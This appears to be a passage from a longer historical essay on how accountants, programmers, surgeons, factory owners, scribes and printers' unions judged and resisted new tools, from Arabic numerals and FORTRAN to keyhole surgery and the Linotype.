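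England adopted Arabic digits late, although its scholars had known them since the twelfth century. Late in that century, the royal treasurer Richard FitzNeal wrote in his guide to the Exchequer that its accountant worked with counters and not by "the rules of Arabian arithmetic". Most of the sheriffs who brought in the taxes were illiterate, but they could follow counters on a table. English merchants in foreign trade were using the digits by the late fifteenth century, but most public accounts did not use them until the seventeenth. Samuel Pepys, the diarist, took private lessons in basic arithmetic after he became a senior naval administrator.

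England also had less need of the digits. Asian Review of Books' *The Craft of Indo-Arabic Numerals*, a review of Danna's 2026 book, reports his point that England had a single silver coinage, while nearly every Italian city had its own money, weights and measures. The digits did not fit medieval units particularly well, since they work in tens and the money went up in twelves and twenties. A bookkeeper with one currency and a good counting board therefore lost little by waiting to adopt them.

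### The payroll that should have taken two hours

Adding machines spread through offices from the late nineteenth century and relieved clerks of one task, adding up columns, but clerical employment did not shrink. *Clerical Employment and Technological Change* (Hunt and Hunt, 1986) reports that clerical workers rose from just under one in ten American employees in 1940 to one in five in 1980. In the 1960s some people had forecast that computers would wipe out much of this work, but they were wrong.

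Arthur Andersen, a large American accounting firm, was among the first champions of the office computer. In 1946 it hired Joseph Glickauf to find out what electronic computers could do for business. To persuade his colleagues, he built a small electronic counter called the Glickiac. He asked auditors to count along with its flashing lights, then sped it up until nobody could follow. After a demonstration in January 1951, the partners agreed to spend whatever was needed to become computer consultants.

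In 1952 General Electric (GE) paid the firm $64,000 to study whether a computer could serve its appliance factory in Louisville, Kentucky. Glickauf recommended a UNIVAC I, which cost about $1.2 million, because IBM had no comparable machine ready. He and his colleagues believed it could calculate the pay of 10,000 employees in two hours. On the first attempt, the payroll was unfinished after 40 hours, and Glickauf had to admit to GE that his team would have to redo it. The system did not work properly until late 1956.

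The accountants in this case were too optimistic about the new tool. A GE payroll clerk who had called the computer useless for payroll would have been right while the project was in trouble, but wrong by 1957. A payroll program has to handle overtime, deductions, tax and people who joined midweek. Clerks already knew how to do this, but the consultants took years to learn how to program a computer to do it. This account comes from the consultants, who did not record what GE's payroll staff thought of the computer or how many of them kept their jobs.

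### Did accountants resist the spreadsheet?

A "spreadsheet" was once a sheet of paper that ran across both open pages of a ledger. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* describes how Dan Bricklin, a Harvard business student who had worked as a programmer, watched a lecturer fill in such a grid on a blackboard in 1978. Whenever the lecturer changed a figure, he had to rub out and rewrite all the others that depended on it. Bricklin and his friend Bob Frankston wrote a program that recalculated the figures automatically. VisiCalc went on sale on 17 October 1979 for the Apple II, an early personal computer.

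A small budget shows what the program saved. Suppose a company expects to sell 1,000 lamps in January at $10 each. Each lamp costs $6 to make, the sales staff earn 5% commission, rent is $1,500 a month, and tax is 20% of profit. The manager then asks what would happen at a price of $11.

| January | Price $10 | Price $11 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Commission | $500 | $550 |
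| Profit before tax | $2,000 | $2,950 |
| Tax | $400 | $590 |
| Profit after tax | $1,600 | $2,360 |

If a price change affected five lines of a 12-month budget with different sales each month, someone working on paper had to recalculate 60 monthly figures and 5 annual totals. At a minute each, that took over an hour, and the manager might then ask about another price. Companies also copied totals from one paper spreadsheet into larger ones, so a single correction could mean hours of work. With VisiCalc, the user typed the new price once and all 65 figures changed within moments.

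There is little evidence that accountants resisted the spreadsheet. Bricklin interviewed accountants while Frankston was writing the code for VisiCalc. Bricklin has recalled that programmers were often unimpressed, because they already knew a computer could add up columns, while people who did such work by hand were thrilled. Most computer magazines ignored VisiCalc for about a year. Its successor, Lotus 1-2-3, appeared in 1983. Mitch Kapor, the founder of Lotus, expected sales of $3 million to $4 million in the first year, but the company took $53 million.

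Inventors and software founders like to remember grateful customers, so their recollections can't settle whether accountants resisted new tools. But those recollections also include complaints. Scott Cook, who founded Intuit, the company behind the bookkeeping program QuickBooks, recalled that more than two dozen investment firms turned him down in the 1980s because they did not believe people would buy home computers or use them to manage their money. If professional bodies of accountants had campaigned against spreadsheets, the founders would have had good reason to mention it.

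Accountants were slow to adopt the spreadsheet. Roman Kepczyk, who joined an Arizona accounting firm in January 1986, more than six years after VisiCalc's release, remembered that most accountants still wrote on multi-column paper pads and added up with desk calculators. As the most junior member of staff, he unpacked the firm's first personal computers. Firms had to buy the machines, train people and move their records, and many already sent ledgers and tax returns to outside data centres. Most new tools require complementary changes like these, which explain the delay without any hostility on the accountants' part.

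A careful accountant could reasonably have objected that a spreadsheet repeats a mistake as quickly as a correct sum. The BBC mentions the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, who left several countries out of an influential calculation because a formula stopped five rows short. It also describes a JP Morgan spreadsheet that divided a measure of risk by the sum of two numbers instead of their average. Because the sum is twice the average, the risk looked half as large as it was, which contributed to a loss of $6 billion.

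### Fewer clerks, more accountants

The United States has lost 400,000 accounting clerks and gained 600,000 accountants since 1980, according to a count by the podcast *Planet Money* that the BBC repeats. The usual explanation is that spreadsheets displaced the clerks and made financial analysis so cheap that companies wanted far more of it.

Official figures show a change in the same direction. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of households, counted about 2 million bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks in 1983 and about 1.7 million in 2000, while the number of accountants and auditors rose from about 1.1 million to 1.6 million. Total employment grew by about a third over those years. At that rate, the number of accountants would have reached nearly 1.5 million, so only about a quarter of their increase exceeded overall job growth. The number of clerks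 would have risen to more than 2.6 million instead of falling.

Figures from before 1983 are hard to compare with later ones because the government changed its list of occupations that year and again in 2003. Changes in job titles also affect the figures. A bookkeeper who earns a degree, or whose employer starts calling her an accountant, may be counted as an accountant even though the amount of work has not changed.

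The early 1980s are especially hard to interpret. Hunt and Hunt noted that clerical employment fell from 1981 to 1982, the only true annual fall in a quarter of a century. Personal computers were arriving in offices, but the country was also in its worst recession since the 1930s. Hunt and Hunt had no data on clerks' output or equipment, so they could look for the effects of computers only indirectly.

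Spreadsheets are also a poor match for the work that disappeared. VisiCalc recalculated budgets and forecasts, which was often the work of analysts and managers. Most clerks spent their days entering transactions, matching invoices and balancing accounts, and accounting packages such as Intuit's QuickBooks, launched in 1991, were a more direct substitute for that work. Demand for accountants had other causes too, including new rules such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made American companies document and test their financial controls. These national totals can't show the separate effect of the spreadsheet.

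Clerical work in accounting is still common. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, updated in August 2026, reports 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 and projects a fall of 85,600, or 6%, by 2035. The Bureau attributes the decline to software that lets fewer people do the same work. It still expects about 144,100 openings a year, all to replace people who retire or change occupation.

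The typical clerk earned $50,670 in 2025, almost exactly the median for all American workers, while the typical accountant or auditor earned $83,680. Accountants usually need a bachelor's degree and clerks do not, so a clerk who lost their job could not simply move into one of the new accounting jobs.

### The expert systems that accountants welcomed

In the 1980s, large accounting firms built expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists. For example, if a client wrote off a machine faster for tax than in its published accounts, the program might prompt the auditor to check that the client had recorded the tax it would owe later. Coopers & Lybrand, then one of the largest firms, developed a system called ExperTAX in the mid-1980s. Staff answered its questions about a client's tax position, and it flagged matters that needed attention, which the firm had previously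 done with a long paper questionnaire.

These programs had many of the same advantages as spreadsheets. Leading firms paid for them, senior accountants supplied the rules, and professors wrote papers about them, but they faded from view in the 1990s. Tax law and accounting standards changed constantly, and specialists had to revise the rules each time. Each system also covered only one narrow subject, so a junior who met an unusual case still had to ask a colleague. Medical expert systems had similar problems.

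Researchers have argued about how complete the decline was. *The expert systems life cycle in AIS research* (Gray, Chiu, Liu and colleagues, 2014) described a rise and fall in academic work on expert systems. *The reports of my death are greatly exaggerated* (Sutton, Holt and Arnold, 2016) replied that research on AI in accounting had continued. Firms may also have kept some of the rules in ordinary audit and tax software, no longer calling them expert systems. Still, stories about inventions that proved their doubters wrong rarely mention ExperTAX, which the experts liked but which did not remake their profession.

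### AI in accounting

Accounting firms have also been keen to adopt machine learning, in which programs find patterns in data instead of following written rules. In *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, Fedyk, Hodson, Khimich and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 CVs to work out how many AI specialists the 36 largest American audit firms had hired, as a measure of their investment in AI. A typical increase in that investment (one standard deviation) was associated with a 5% lower chance that a client would later have to correct its accounts, and with 0.9% lower audit fees.

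The same increase was associated with 3.6% fewer accounting employees after three years and 7.1% fewer after four. Unlike in the usual story of the spreadsheet, the number of accountants themselves fell. But firms that hire AI specialists may differ from others in ways the comparison doesn't account for, and the data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

The newer tools, which can read an invoice or draft an email to a client, appear to speed up routine bookkeeping. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) surveyed 277 accountants and examined records from 79 small and medium-sized firms that used AI-based accounting software. Accountants who used AI served 55% more clients a week. They shifted about 8.5% of their time, or more than three hours of a 40-hour week, from data entry to checking work and talking to clients. Firms finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Some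 of the 55% difference probably reflects who chose to use AI, because busy and capable accountants may be quicker to try new software.

The number of accounting graduates in the United States was falling before ChatGPT appeared, so AI is an unlikely cause of the shortage of young accountants that some people blame on it. According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the number of new bachelor's degrees in accounting had been falling by 1% to 3% a year since 2015-16, then fell by 7.8% in 2021-22. Likelier causes are low starting pay compared with finance and technology, and the fifth year of study that most states long required for a licence. Enrolment was rising again by 2025.

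A more serious worry is how juniors will learn. New auditors have traditionally spent their first years checking invoices and comparing bank statements with ledgers, learning to recognise suspicious entries by seeing thousands of ordinary ones. If software does that work, firms may hire fewer juniors and give them less practice, and would notice the problem only years later, when they needed experienced reviewers. Kepczyk spent his first busy season in 1986 reconciling bank statements on a spreadsheet and became a partner six years later.

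## Were experts wrong to find the first versions poor?

An expert who calls a new tool poor may be judging the current version or predicting how later versions will perform. Anyone can check the judgement at the time by comparing the tool with the old method. Predicting is harder, and long experience with the old method may not help much. General Electric's payroll computer, for example, failed at first and later worked.

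Tools that later succeed can look poor at first for four reasons. One is that the early version is often worse than the old method, because users have had decades to fix the old method's faults and no time to fix the new tool's. ENIAC's vacuum tubes are an example.

Critics may also judge a tool only on the old task and overlook the new work it makes possible. For instance, the programmers who were unimpressed by the first spreadsheet gave little weight to how quickly a manager could now try a different price.

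Sometimes a new tool brings gains only after complementary changes, so early buyers see little return. The expert judging it may also have a stake in the old method, just as the people selling it have a stake in the new one. A stake is a good reason to want a measurement as well as an opinion, but it does not make a judgement false. George Stibitz had a stake in a rival to ENIAC and was still right about ENIAC's schedule.

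### Could a machine write efficient programs?

A computer follows simple instructions, such as fetching a number from storage or adding it to another. In the early 1950s programmers wrote these instructions themselves, usually in short codes that each stood for one instruction. A compiler is a program that translates commands written more like ordinary algebra into these instructions. In late 1953 John Backus, a programmer at IBM, proposed a compiler for the 704, the company's next large scientific computer. The result was FORTRAN, short for "formula translation".

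Most programmers did not believe that FORTRAN would work well. *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981) gives two good reasons for their doubt. The "automatic programming" systems of the day, one of which Backus had written, made a computer run five or ten times slower. Promoters had also claimed that these systems had an almost human understanding of what users wanted, but customers found them clumsy and full of exceptions.

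The slowness came mainly from floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers by storing each one as a set of digits and a scale. Early machines had no circuits for it, so each operation needed a long routine, and the time spent on these routines made other waste less noticeable. Suppose a hand-written program spends 90 seconds on these routines and 10 seconds on bookkeeping, such as finding the next number in a table. A compiler that doubles the bookkeeping time raises the total from 100 seconds to 110, which few people would mind. The 704 had floating-point circuits and did the arithmetic about ten times faster. On that machine the hand-written program would take 9 + 10 = 19 seconds and the compiled one 9 + 20 = 29, about 50% longer. Doubters therefore had reason to expect a compiler to look worse on the new computer.

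Programmers and coders also had a reason to dislike compilers, which threatened their status and their jobs. In a 1980 memoir of the 1950s, Backus described programmers who saw themselves as a "priesthood" guarding skills too hard for ordinary people. He wrote that they welcomed small aids that relieved them of clerical drudgery but were hostile to plans that would let outsiders program. FORTRAN was such a plan, since its team wanted engineers and scientists to write their own programs. Grace Hopper (1955), who led the work on an early compiler for the UNIVAC, called "the replacement of the coder by the computer" a greater advantage than the saving in machine time.

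Backus was not neutral about why people had doubted him, but in *Transcript of Presentation*, the record of a talk he gave in 1978, he also called the scepticism of IBM's customers "not really unreasonable". The customers had heard glowing descriptions of such systems before.

The case for a compiler rested on costs that programmers usually left out when they compared running times. At a typical computing centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If a centre spent $50,000 a month on programmers and $50,000 on the computer, and debugging took half the computer's time, writing and correcting programs cost $75,000 of the $100,000. That share would rise as computers became cheaper. Running time still mattered, especially to the aircraft companies that were the 704's main customers and had very large calculations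 to run.

In late 1954 and early 1955 Backus and two colleagues gave five or six talks to customers who had ordered a 704. Most listeners did not believe that compiled programs would be efficient, and they offered almost no useful criticism. The team thought customers might well reject FORTRAN if, in its first months, it ran ordinary scientific programs at only half the speed of hand-written ones. They therefore treated designing the language as the easy part and made the speed of compiled programs their main goal.

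Much of the speed came from shortcuts that good programmers already used by hand. FORTRAN stored a table as one long list of numbers, column by column. To find the entry in row 3, column 5 of a table with 20 rows, the computer can multiply 20 by the four earlier columns and add 3, which gives position 83. To reach the same row in column 6, it only has to add 20, which was much faster than multiplying. The compiler analysed the structure of the whole program to find places where it could do this. It rearranged some calculations so thoroughly that the team suspected an error until they studied the output and found it was correct. Backus thought no other compiler handled loops and tables as well until the middle or late 1960s.

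The doubters were right that every system they had used was slow, but they took this as evidence that nobody could build a fast one. Earlier compilers had not tested that belief, because their designers mostly wanted to make programs easier to write. According to Backus, only his team was trying to produce really efficient programs.

The team was too optimistic about other things. It promised the compiler in about six months, and for two years it kept thinking it was six months from finishing. IBM released FORTRAN in April 1957. The 1954 plan also said the language should virtually eliminate debugging, and because the team expected this, the first version was poor at finding users' mistakes.

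### What the measurements showed

*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes one job. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer wrote the program in four hours, using 47 FORTRAN statements. The IBM 704 took six minutes to turn these into about 1,000 instructions. The first results were wrong, but he traced the error to a single statement, rewrote it and got a correct program. He estimated that coding by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and would not have made the program appreciably faster. The FORTRAN team chose this example itself and warned that one case is seldom a good measure of a system.

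Better figures came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records of both FORTRAN and hand coding. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reported that a debugged instruction cost the company about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. Users found that compiled programs ran at about the same speed as hand-written ones and often took a tenth of the time to write.

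IBM had an interest in these numbers, but its customers' use of FORTRAN is consistent with them. In April 1958, a year after the release, more than half of 26 sites surveyed were using FORTRAN for over half of their problems. By that autumn, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the machine instructions for some 66 computers at about 60 sites. Asked in 1978 why the sceptics had come round so quickly, Backus answered that "mainly it was economics" (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).

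Even so, some users had trouble with the first version. In the same transcript, George Ryckman of General Motors recalled that programs of more than 300 to 400 statements were usually uneconomic, because users had to recompile the whole program after every correction and the 704 tended to break down during long runs. FORTRAN II, released in the spring of 1958, let them compile a program in separate pieces. The language became firmly established in General Motors' research laboratories only after that release.

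Not all customers needed the speed that Backus had staked the project on. Alan Perlis and his colleagues built a simpler compiler, called IT, for the IBM 650, a smaller computer that many universities owned. It was running before IBM released FORTRAN, and Perlis used to ask in talks why FORTRAN had taken 25 person-years when one of his students had written an IT compiler in a summer. By late 1958, about 265 sites with a 650 had asked for programs that let the machine accept FORTRAN, and at least one of these programs worked by translating FORTRAN into IT. IBM did not know how much the sites used them. For the large aircraft calculations, though, the doubters were right to judge FORTRAN by its speed, and it was fast enough.

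### The operation that Erich Mühe could not sell

The gallbladder is a small pouch under the liver that stores bile, and surgeons often remove it when gallstones cause trouble. Until the late 1980s they usually did so through a cut of three to six inches. *Technological Change in “Ordinary Medicine”* (Tang, 2020), a history of the keyhole surgery that replaced this operation, reports that the older method could mean a week in hospital and up to seven weeks of recovery. In the keyhole version, the surgeon works with long instruments through three or four half-inch cuts and watches a screen showing the view from a camera in the patient's abdomen. Patients could return to usual activities within one to seven days.

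Erich Mühe, head of surgery at the county hospital in Böblingen, Germany, performed the first keyhole gallbladder removal on 12 September 1985. He knew that the German gynaecologist Kurt Semm had removed an appendix in a similar way in 1980, and he designed his own viewing instrument, the "Galloscope". He described the operation at the German Surgical Society's congress in April 1986.

Historians and surgeons agree that Mühe's talk went badly, but not on how badly. *Erich Mühe and the rejection of laparoscopic cholecystectomy (1985)* (Litynski, 1998) says that the profession ignored the idea. *Twenty years after Erich Muhe* (Jani, Rajan and colleagues, 2006) says that he was "severely derided and criticized". *The First Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Reynolds, 2001) reports that the audience was sceptical and the society left the lecture out of its published proceedings. A second audience,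 in Cologne that October, showed little interest. Mühe carried on and had done 97 of the operations by March 1987. Histories of keyhole surgery also report that he faced a manslaughter charge after one of his patients died.

Reynolds attributes the reaction to surgeons' belief that large problems required large incisions. Reynolds, an American surgeon who had designed the clip applier that Mühe used, was Mühe's ally, but others confirm that surgeons thought this way. Anwar and Pappas (2026), in *A History of Cholecystectomy*, recall that before 1990 general surgeons often taught their trainees that incisions healed "side-to-side, not end-to-end", which some took to mean that a long cut healed as well as a short one. By that reasoning, a large cut gave the surgeon a better view and more room without making the patient heal any worse. The critics judged the new operation by how it affected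 the surgeon's work, but its main benefit was to the patient's recovery.

But the operation that Mühe's critics dismissed differed somewhat from the one that succeeded. After his first six patients, Mühe stopped using the optical system and no longer inflated the abdomen with gas. He treated the next 88 through a tube and a single 2.5-centimetre cut just below the ribs. Philippe Mouret, a surgeon in Lyon, was the first to perform the operation with a video camera, in 1987. Terblanche (1991), in *Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, credited small television cameras, good colour pictures and purpose-made instruments with making safe keyhole surgery possible. A German surgeon in 1986 therefore had some reason to distrust an operation done through a tube, even if he was wrong about the size of the cut.

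Papadia (2026), in *The Pioneer, the Reprimand, and the Surgical Innovation Framework We Ignored*, credits the society for a different reason. He argues that its scepticism, though badly expressed, may have reflected a sound instinct that new operations need oversight, because Mühe had done 94 before any formal presentation. That figure is hard to reconcile with Litynski's dates, which put the presentation seven months after the first operation and the 97th operation eleven months after the presentation. But Papadia's broader point holds, because nobody was comparing Mühe's patients with a matched group who had open surgery.

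The German Surgical Society gave Mühe its Anniversary Award in April 1992. Its president called his work one of the greatest original achievements of German medicine in recent history. By then surgeons in France and the United States had made the operation routine, mostly without knowing about him.

### Why the fear of harm was sound

By 1993, surgeons in Canada and the United States were doing at least 80% of gallbladder removals by keyhole surgery. Tang traces the surge of American interest to videos that surgeons saw at the trade stands of two conferences in 1989. Patients had seen advertisements and asked for the method, and gallbladder removal was the operation that general surgeons performed most often. Surgeons who did not learn the method risked losing patients to those who did, so they had a financial reason to adopt it. Some leading university hospitals nevertheless prohibited keyhole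 surgery at first, according to *Laparoscopic and Robot-Assisted Hepatic Surgery*, a historical review.

Surgeons particularly feared cutting the common bile duct, which drains the liver, because doing so is a serious injury. The gallbladder empties into this duct through a short tube, the cystic duct, which the surgeon has to cut while leaving the common duct alone. On a screen, and without fingers on the tissue, a surgeon can easily mistake one for the other, especially when the cystic duct is short. Jani and colleagues describe a safeguard that the surgeon Steven Strasberg later proposed, in which surgeons clear away the surrounding tissue and cut nothing until they see exactly two structures, the cystic duct and its artery, entering the gallbladder.

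Two sets of figures show what happened to the injury rate, one from SAGES, the American society for surgeons who work with such cameras, and one from a 1993 US National Institutes of Health panel, whose estimates Tang quotes.

| Share of patients with a bile duct injury | SAGES | 1993 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Keyhole surgery, early years | 0.5% | up to 0.5% |
| Keyhole surgery, later | about 0.2% | not applicable |

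In 100,000 operations, the SAGES rates would mean 100 injuries with open surgery, 500 with keyhole surgery in its early years and about 200 later. The risk was much higher for a surgeon's first patients. A study of 8,839 operations by 55 surgeons estimated that a surgeon's chance of injuring the bile duct fell from 1.7% in the first operation to 0.17% by the fiftieth. Inexperience may not explain all the injuries, because the rate stopped falling at around 0.2%, which is roughly the panel's figure for open surgery and twice the SAGES figure.

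Both the critics who predicted harm from keyhole surgery and the surgeons who predicted its success were right. Keyhole patients had less pain and went home sooner. Jani and colleagues cite a comparison that found deaths 80% lower than with open surgery, even after adjusting for differences between the patients. But Jacques Périssat, one of the French pioneers, told Tang in an interview that the senior French professors who rejected his operation had been right to fear that surgeons would endanger patients while learning it.

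### Who may operate?

Several of the loudest warnings came from people who performed the operation. In March 1990 Alfred Cuschieri, George Berci and Charles McSherry wrote in the *American Journal of Surgery* that careless use would cause catastrophic complications and even deaths. Cuschieri and Berci were early keyhole surgeons. The three wanted the operation limited for the time being to planned studies at specialised centres, and asked surgical organisations to set rules for training.

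American surgical societies had little power to restrict the operation in this way. They could publish advice, but hospitals decide which procedures each surgeon may perform. Meanwhile, surgeons were filling courses that lasted one to three days, some paid for by instrument makers. Périssat remembered advertisements that promised to teach the operation in three days at a Hilton hotel.

The societies therefore wrote guidelines for hospitals. The American College of Surgeons' *Surgical societies seek control of the “laparoscopic revolution”* summarises the main ones. In 1990 the College recommended that surgeons do the keyhole operation only if they were qualified to do the open one and could treat the keyhole operation's complications. SAGES wanted training to include hands-on laboratory practice and time watching an experienced surgeon, and said that a short course without supervised practice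 was no substitute.

The College's rule also protected surgeons' territory. Gynaecologists and gastroenterologists already used similar instruments, and the College worried that they would begin removing gallbladders. But the safety argument for keeping them out was strong, because anyone who cuts the common bile duct may have to open the abdomen at once.

The societies' advice was voluntary, and badly trained surgeons kept operating. After well-publicised cases of serious harm, New York State's Department of Health sent every hospital in the state a memorandum with training requirements and rules for granting privileges. SAGES then updated its guidelines. Tang argues that the type of course mattered less than what a surgeon did afterwards, since the courses run by academic surgeons also lasted only a weekend. Many surgeons practised with the instruments and assisted more experienced colleagues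 before they operated alone.

The learning-curve figures support the demand for supervision. If a surgeon's first operations carry most of the extra danger, an experienced colleague at the operating table can help more than another lecture. However, the rules and the best evidence both came late. The first randomised trial to show better results than open surgery appeared in 1992, after most American surgeons had already switched.

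### Factories that waited forty years for electricity

Gains can also arrive late when nobody doubts that a tool works. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, gives the standard example. It appeared while economists were puzzling over why computers had not visibly raised productivity. The first central power stations, which generated electricity with dynamos, opened in New York and London in the early 1880s. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories, and their share passed half only around 1920.

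In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long iron shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Suppose the shafts and belts used 30 horsepower whenever they turned, and each of 20 machines needed 3. With only five machines working, the engine had to supply 45 horsepower to do 15 horsepower of useful work.

Many owners at first used electric motors to turn the old shafts, so they kept most of this waste. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then stop one machine without affecting the rest, and place machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft. Builders could put up lighter, single-storey factories because the ceilings no longer had to carry heavy shafting.

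All this required new buildings and new ways of organising work, and an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had little reason to scrap it. An owner who said in 1900 that electric motors would save him little was probably right about his own factory. The gains came in the 1920s. Productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year faster from 1919 to 1929 than in the previous decade, and David attributed roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of electric motors. His estimate rests on a statistical association across industries, so it may include the effect of other improvements owners made when they rebuilt.

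David offered the dynamo as a reason for patience with computers, but the economist Jack Triplett disputed the comparison in *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1999). Computer prices had been falling for decades, far faster than the price of electric power ever fell. Steam and water power also survived alongside electricity for a long time, whereas computers had quickly replaced older ways of calculating. Slow replacement therefore could not explain why the gains from computers were still hard to find in the 1980s.

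## What did guilds, unions and professional bodies do about new tools?

A factory owner could decide alone to put off buying electric motors, but workers who disliked a new tool usually needed an organisation to act for them. These organisations have responded in five ways. They have tried to forbid the tool, limited who may use it, bargained for a share of its gains, taken it over, or redefined the work so that the tool counts as an aid. Many have tried more than one, and the American printers' union tried four in less than a century.

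### Appeals to forbid the tool

Printing began in Venice in 1469, and the city's printers brought out 176 editions in their first five years, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *The war against printing*. Between August 1473 and December 1474, Filippo de Strata, a Benedictine monk and scribe on the nearby island of Murano, appealed to the Doge, the city's head of state, against the printers. History of Information's *Scribe Filippo de Strata's Polemic Against Printing* dates the appeal by the short reign of the Doge he addressed.

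De Strata complained that printers sold indecent books so cheaply that anyone could buy them, and that young girls were learning sin from the Roman poet Ovid. He also complained about money, writing that printers guzzled wine while the Italian writer "lives like a beast in a stall". His monastery earned income from copying, so he had a stake in opposing print. But he also feared that printed religious texts would spread serious mistakes, and many scholars agreed with him. A typesetter's mistake was repeated in every copy of an edition, so it could spoil 300 books where a scribe's would spoil one.

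The Doge ignored de Strata, according to Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail*. Venice left printing almost uncontrolled until 1515, when it appointed Andrea Navagero to check books before publication. Primary Sources on Copyright, an online archive, describes his main concern as securing correct editions. Some forty years after de Strata's appeal, the city had acted on his best argument, but by inspecting the printers' work. Critics like him had gradually fallen quiet as printed books filled the city, according to the New York Academy of Medicine's *The Culture of Venetian Print*.

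The Luddites, who broke textile machines in the English Midlands and North in the 1810s, had no recognised body to speak for them, and Parliament had outlawed trade unions. Many were skilled men who had served seven-year apprenticeships, such as Yorkshire's croppers, who trimmed finished cloth. The croppers had spent years asking Parliament to enforce an old law against one of the machines they feared, but Parliament repealed the law in 1809. Transformer puts the number of active Luddites in the low thousands at most, in a textile industry that employed up to a million people. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers and made machine-breaking a capital offence. By 1817 about a third of Yorkshire's croppers were out of work, according to a petition they sent to Parliament.

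Bans were more likely to work when a guild could get a government to enforce them. Even then, they were often narrow. The Florentine money-changers' rule about numerals, for example, covered only what members wrote in their books.

### What scribes did next

In 1492 Johannes Trithemius, abbot of the Benedictine monastery of Sponheim in western Germany, wrote *In Praise of Scribes*, which urged monks to keep copying by hand because it saved them from idleness and fixed scripture in their minds. He also thought writing on parchment would last a thousand years, while a printed book on paper might last two hundred. He did not ask anyone to ban the press, and he told monks to copy useful printed books to preserve them.

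Trithemius was wrong about paper. Printers of his day used tough paper made from linen rags, and many thousands of their books have survived for more than five hundred years. He also used printers himself, both for *In Praise of Scribes*, published in Mainz in 1494, and for much of his other work.

His redefinition suited monks, who copied partly as a religious duty. Scribes who copied for a living had to find customers, and some of them took up the press. Peter Schöffer had copied manuscripts in Paris before he worked for Johannes Gutenberg, and he went on to run one of the most successful printing houses in Mainz. Colard Mansion, a scribe and bookseller in Bruges, became a printer in the 1470s. Others found work adding coloured initials and headings by hand in the spaces that early printers often left blank. That work shrank as printers learned to produce the decoration themselves.

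In the German lands, the copying of whole books by hand peaked around 1470, less than twenty years after Gutenberg's Bible, and had fallen steeply by the 1490s. People still needed handwritten letters, contracts and official records. In Paris, masters who taught handwriting and examined disputed documents formed their own guild in 1570. Nobody counted how many book scribes moved into other handwriting work and how many lost their living.

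### Who may run the machine?

Typesetters picked metal letters out of a case by hand and arranged them into lines. By 1870 machines could do this at three times the speed of a fast typesetter. But after printing, someone had to sort every letter back into its place, and the machines paid for themselves only if boys or women did the sorting at low wages. The London Society of Compositors, the typesetters' union, never allowed this. According to History of Information's *Why Linotype Succeeded*, London printers therefore rarely used the machines, while several newspapers outside the capital used them between 1870 and 1900.

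The Society's rule worked because it controlled a job the machine needed. The Linotype, which a New York newspaper first used in 1886, removed the need for that job. Its operator typed on a keyboard, and the machine assembled small brass moulds, cast a whole line from molten lead and returned the moulds to their store. After printing, workers melted the lead down instead of sorting it.

In the United States, the International Typographical Union (ITU) at first underrated the Linotype and then took control of the work on it. In February 1891 an article in the union's journal called the machines overrated. The union's judgement changed because its delegates went to watch an improved model. In a report summarised in the journal the next month, they found the machine's lines clear and evenly spaced, warned of great changes and advised the union to seek control of the new work. In 1892 the union's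 New York branch signed a contract with the *New York Tribune* that gave its members jurisdiction over the machines.

By January 1904, local branches of the International Typographical Union (ITU) had reported 7,129 typesetting machines in their areas, 6,375 of them Linotypes. The economist George Barnett gave these figures in *Machinery and Labor* (1926), where he asked whether other unions could copy the ITU's policy. Those who lost out were mainly older and more narrowly trained hand compositors. Thousands of them could not get machine work, and the union collected a levy from its employed members to pay them a little relief.

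The Linotype affected workers in Melbourne unevenly. The city's Old Treasury Building, a museum, reports that *The Age* cut its compositors from 120 to 44 when the machines arrived in the 1890s. In 1926 Linotype operators at the Melbourne *Herald* averaged £12 to £14 a week, about three times the basic wage for men. Their unions kept tight control of the trade, and women could not enter it.

American printers also kept women out. Hochwald (1988), in *Cold Type*, a study of New York's newspaper workers, argues that this later hurt the men. The union had treated women typesetters as unskilled whatever their experience, and so tied its members' claim to skill to physical strength and a particular machine. When typesetting became ordinary typing, employers gave most of it to clerical workers, many of them women. American surgeons similarly limited entry to keyhole surgery, though they had a better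 safety argument.

### The New York typesetters' bargain

Non-union newspapers such as the *Los Angeles Times* began installing computerised typesetting equipment in the 1950s, according to WNYC Studios. In New York the printers belonged to Typographical Union No. 6, a branch of the ITU so powerful that newspapermen called it "Big Six". In December 1962 its president, Bertram Powers, called a strike that lasted 114 days. His *Los Angeles Times* obituary, *Bertram A. Powers, 84; led strike against eight New York papers*, reports that the strike and the lockout it provoked affected 20,000 employees. Over the next five years four of the city's dailies closed or merged, and Powers' critics blamed the strike.

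The printers won higher wages and a common expiry date for all the newspaper unions' contracts, and accepted limited use of automated equipment. But *The Last Hot-Type Printer Puts Down His Tools* (Dunlap, 2016) reports that the publishers had lost so much money that they resolved to automate as fast as they could. In July 1964 the foreman of the *New York Times* composing room announced that an IBM computer would arrive within the month, and assured Powers that it was no threat to the printers. Powers replied that the paper could not install it without the union's agreement.

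In 1965 the printers' union won a veto over automation. When the *New York Post* wanted to install a computer, the union demanded half of the savings in wages, and the publisher, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine, according to Time's *Newsmen v. Printers*. Printers also kept an old right to reset advertisements that arrived ready to print. *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away* (2019) describes how they set the text a second time and then melted down the type.

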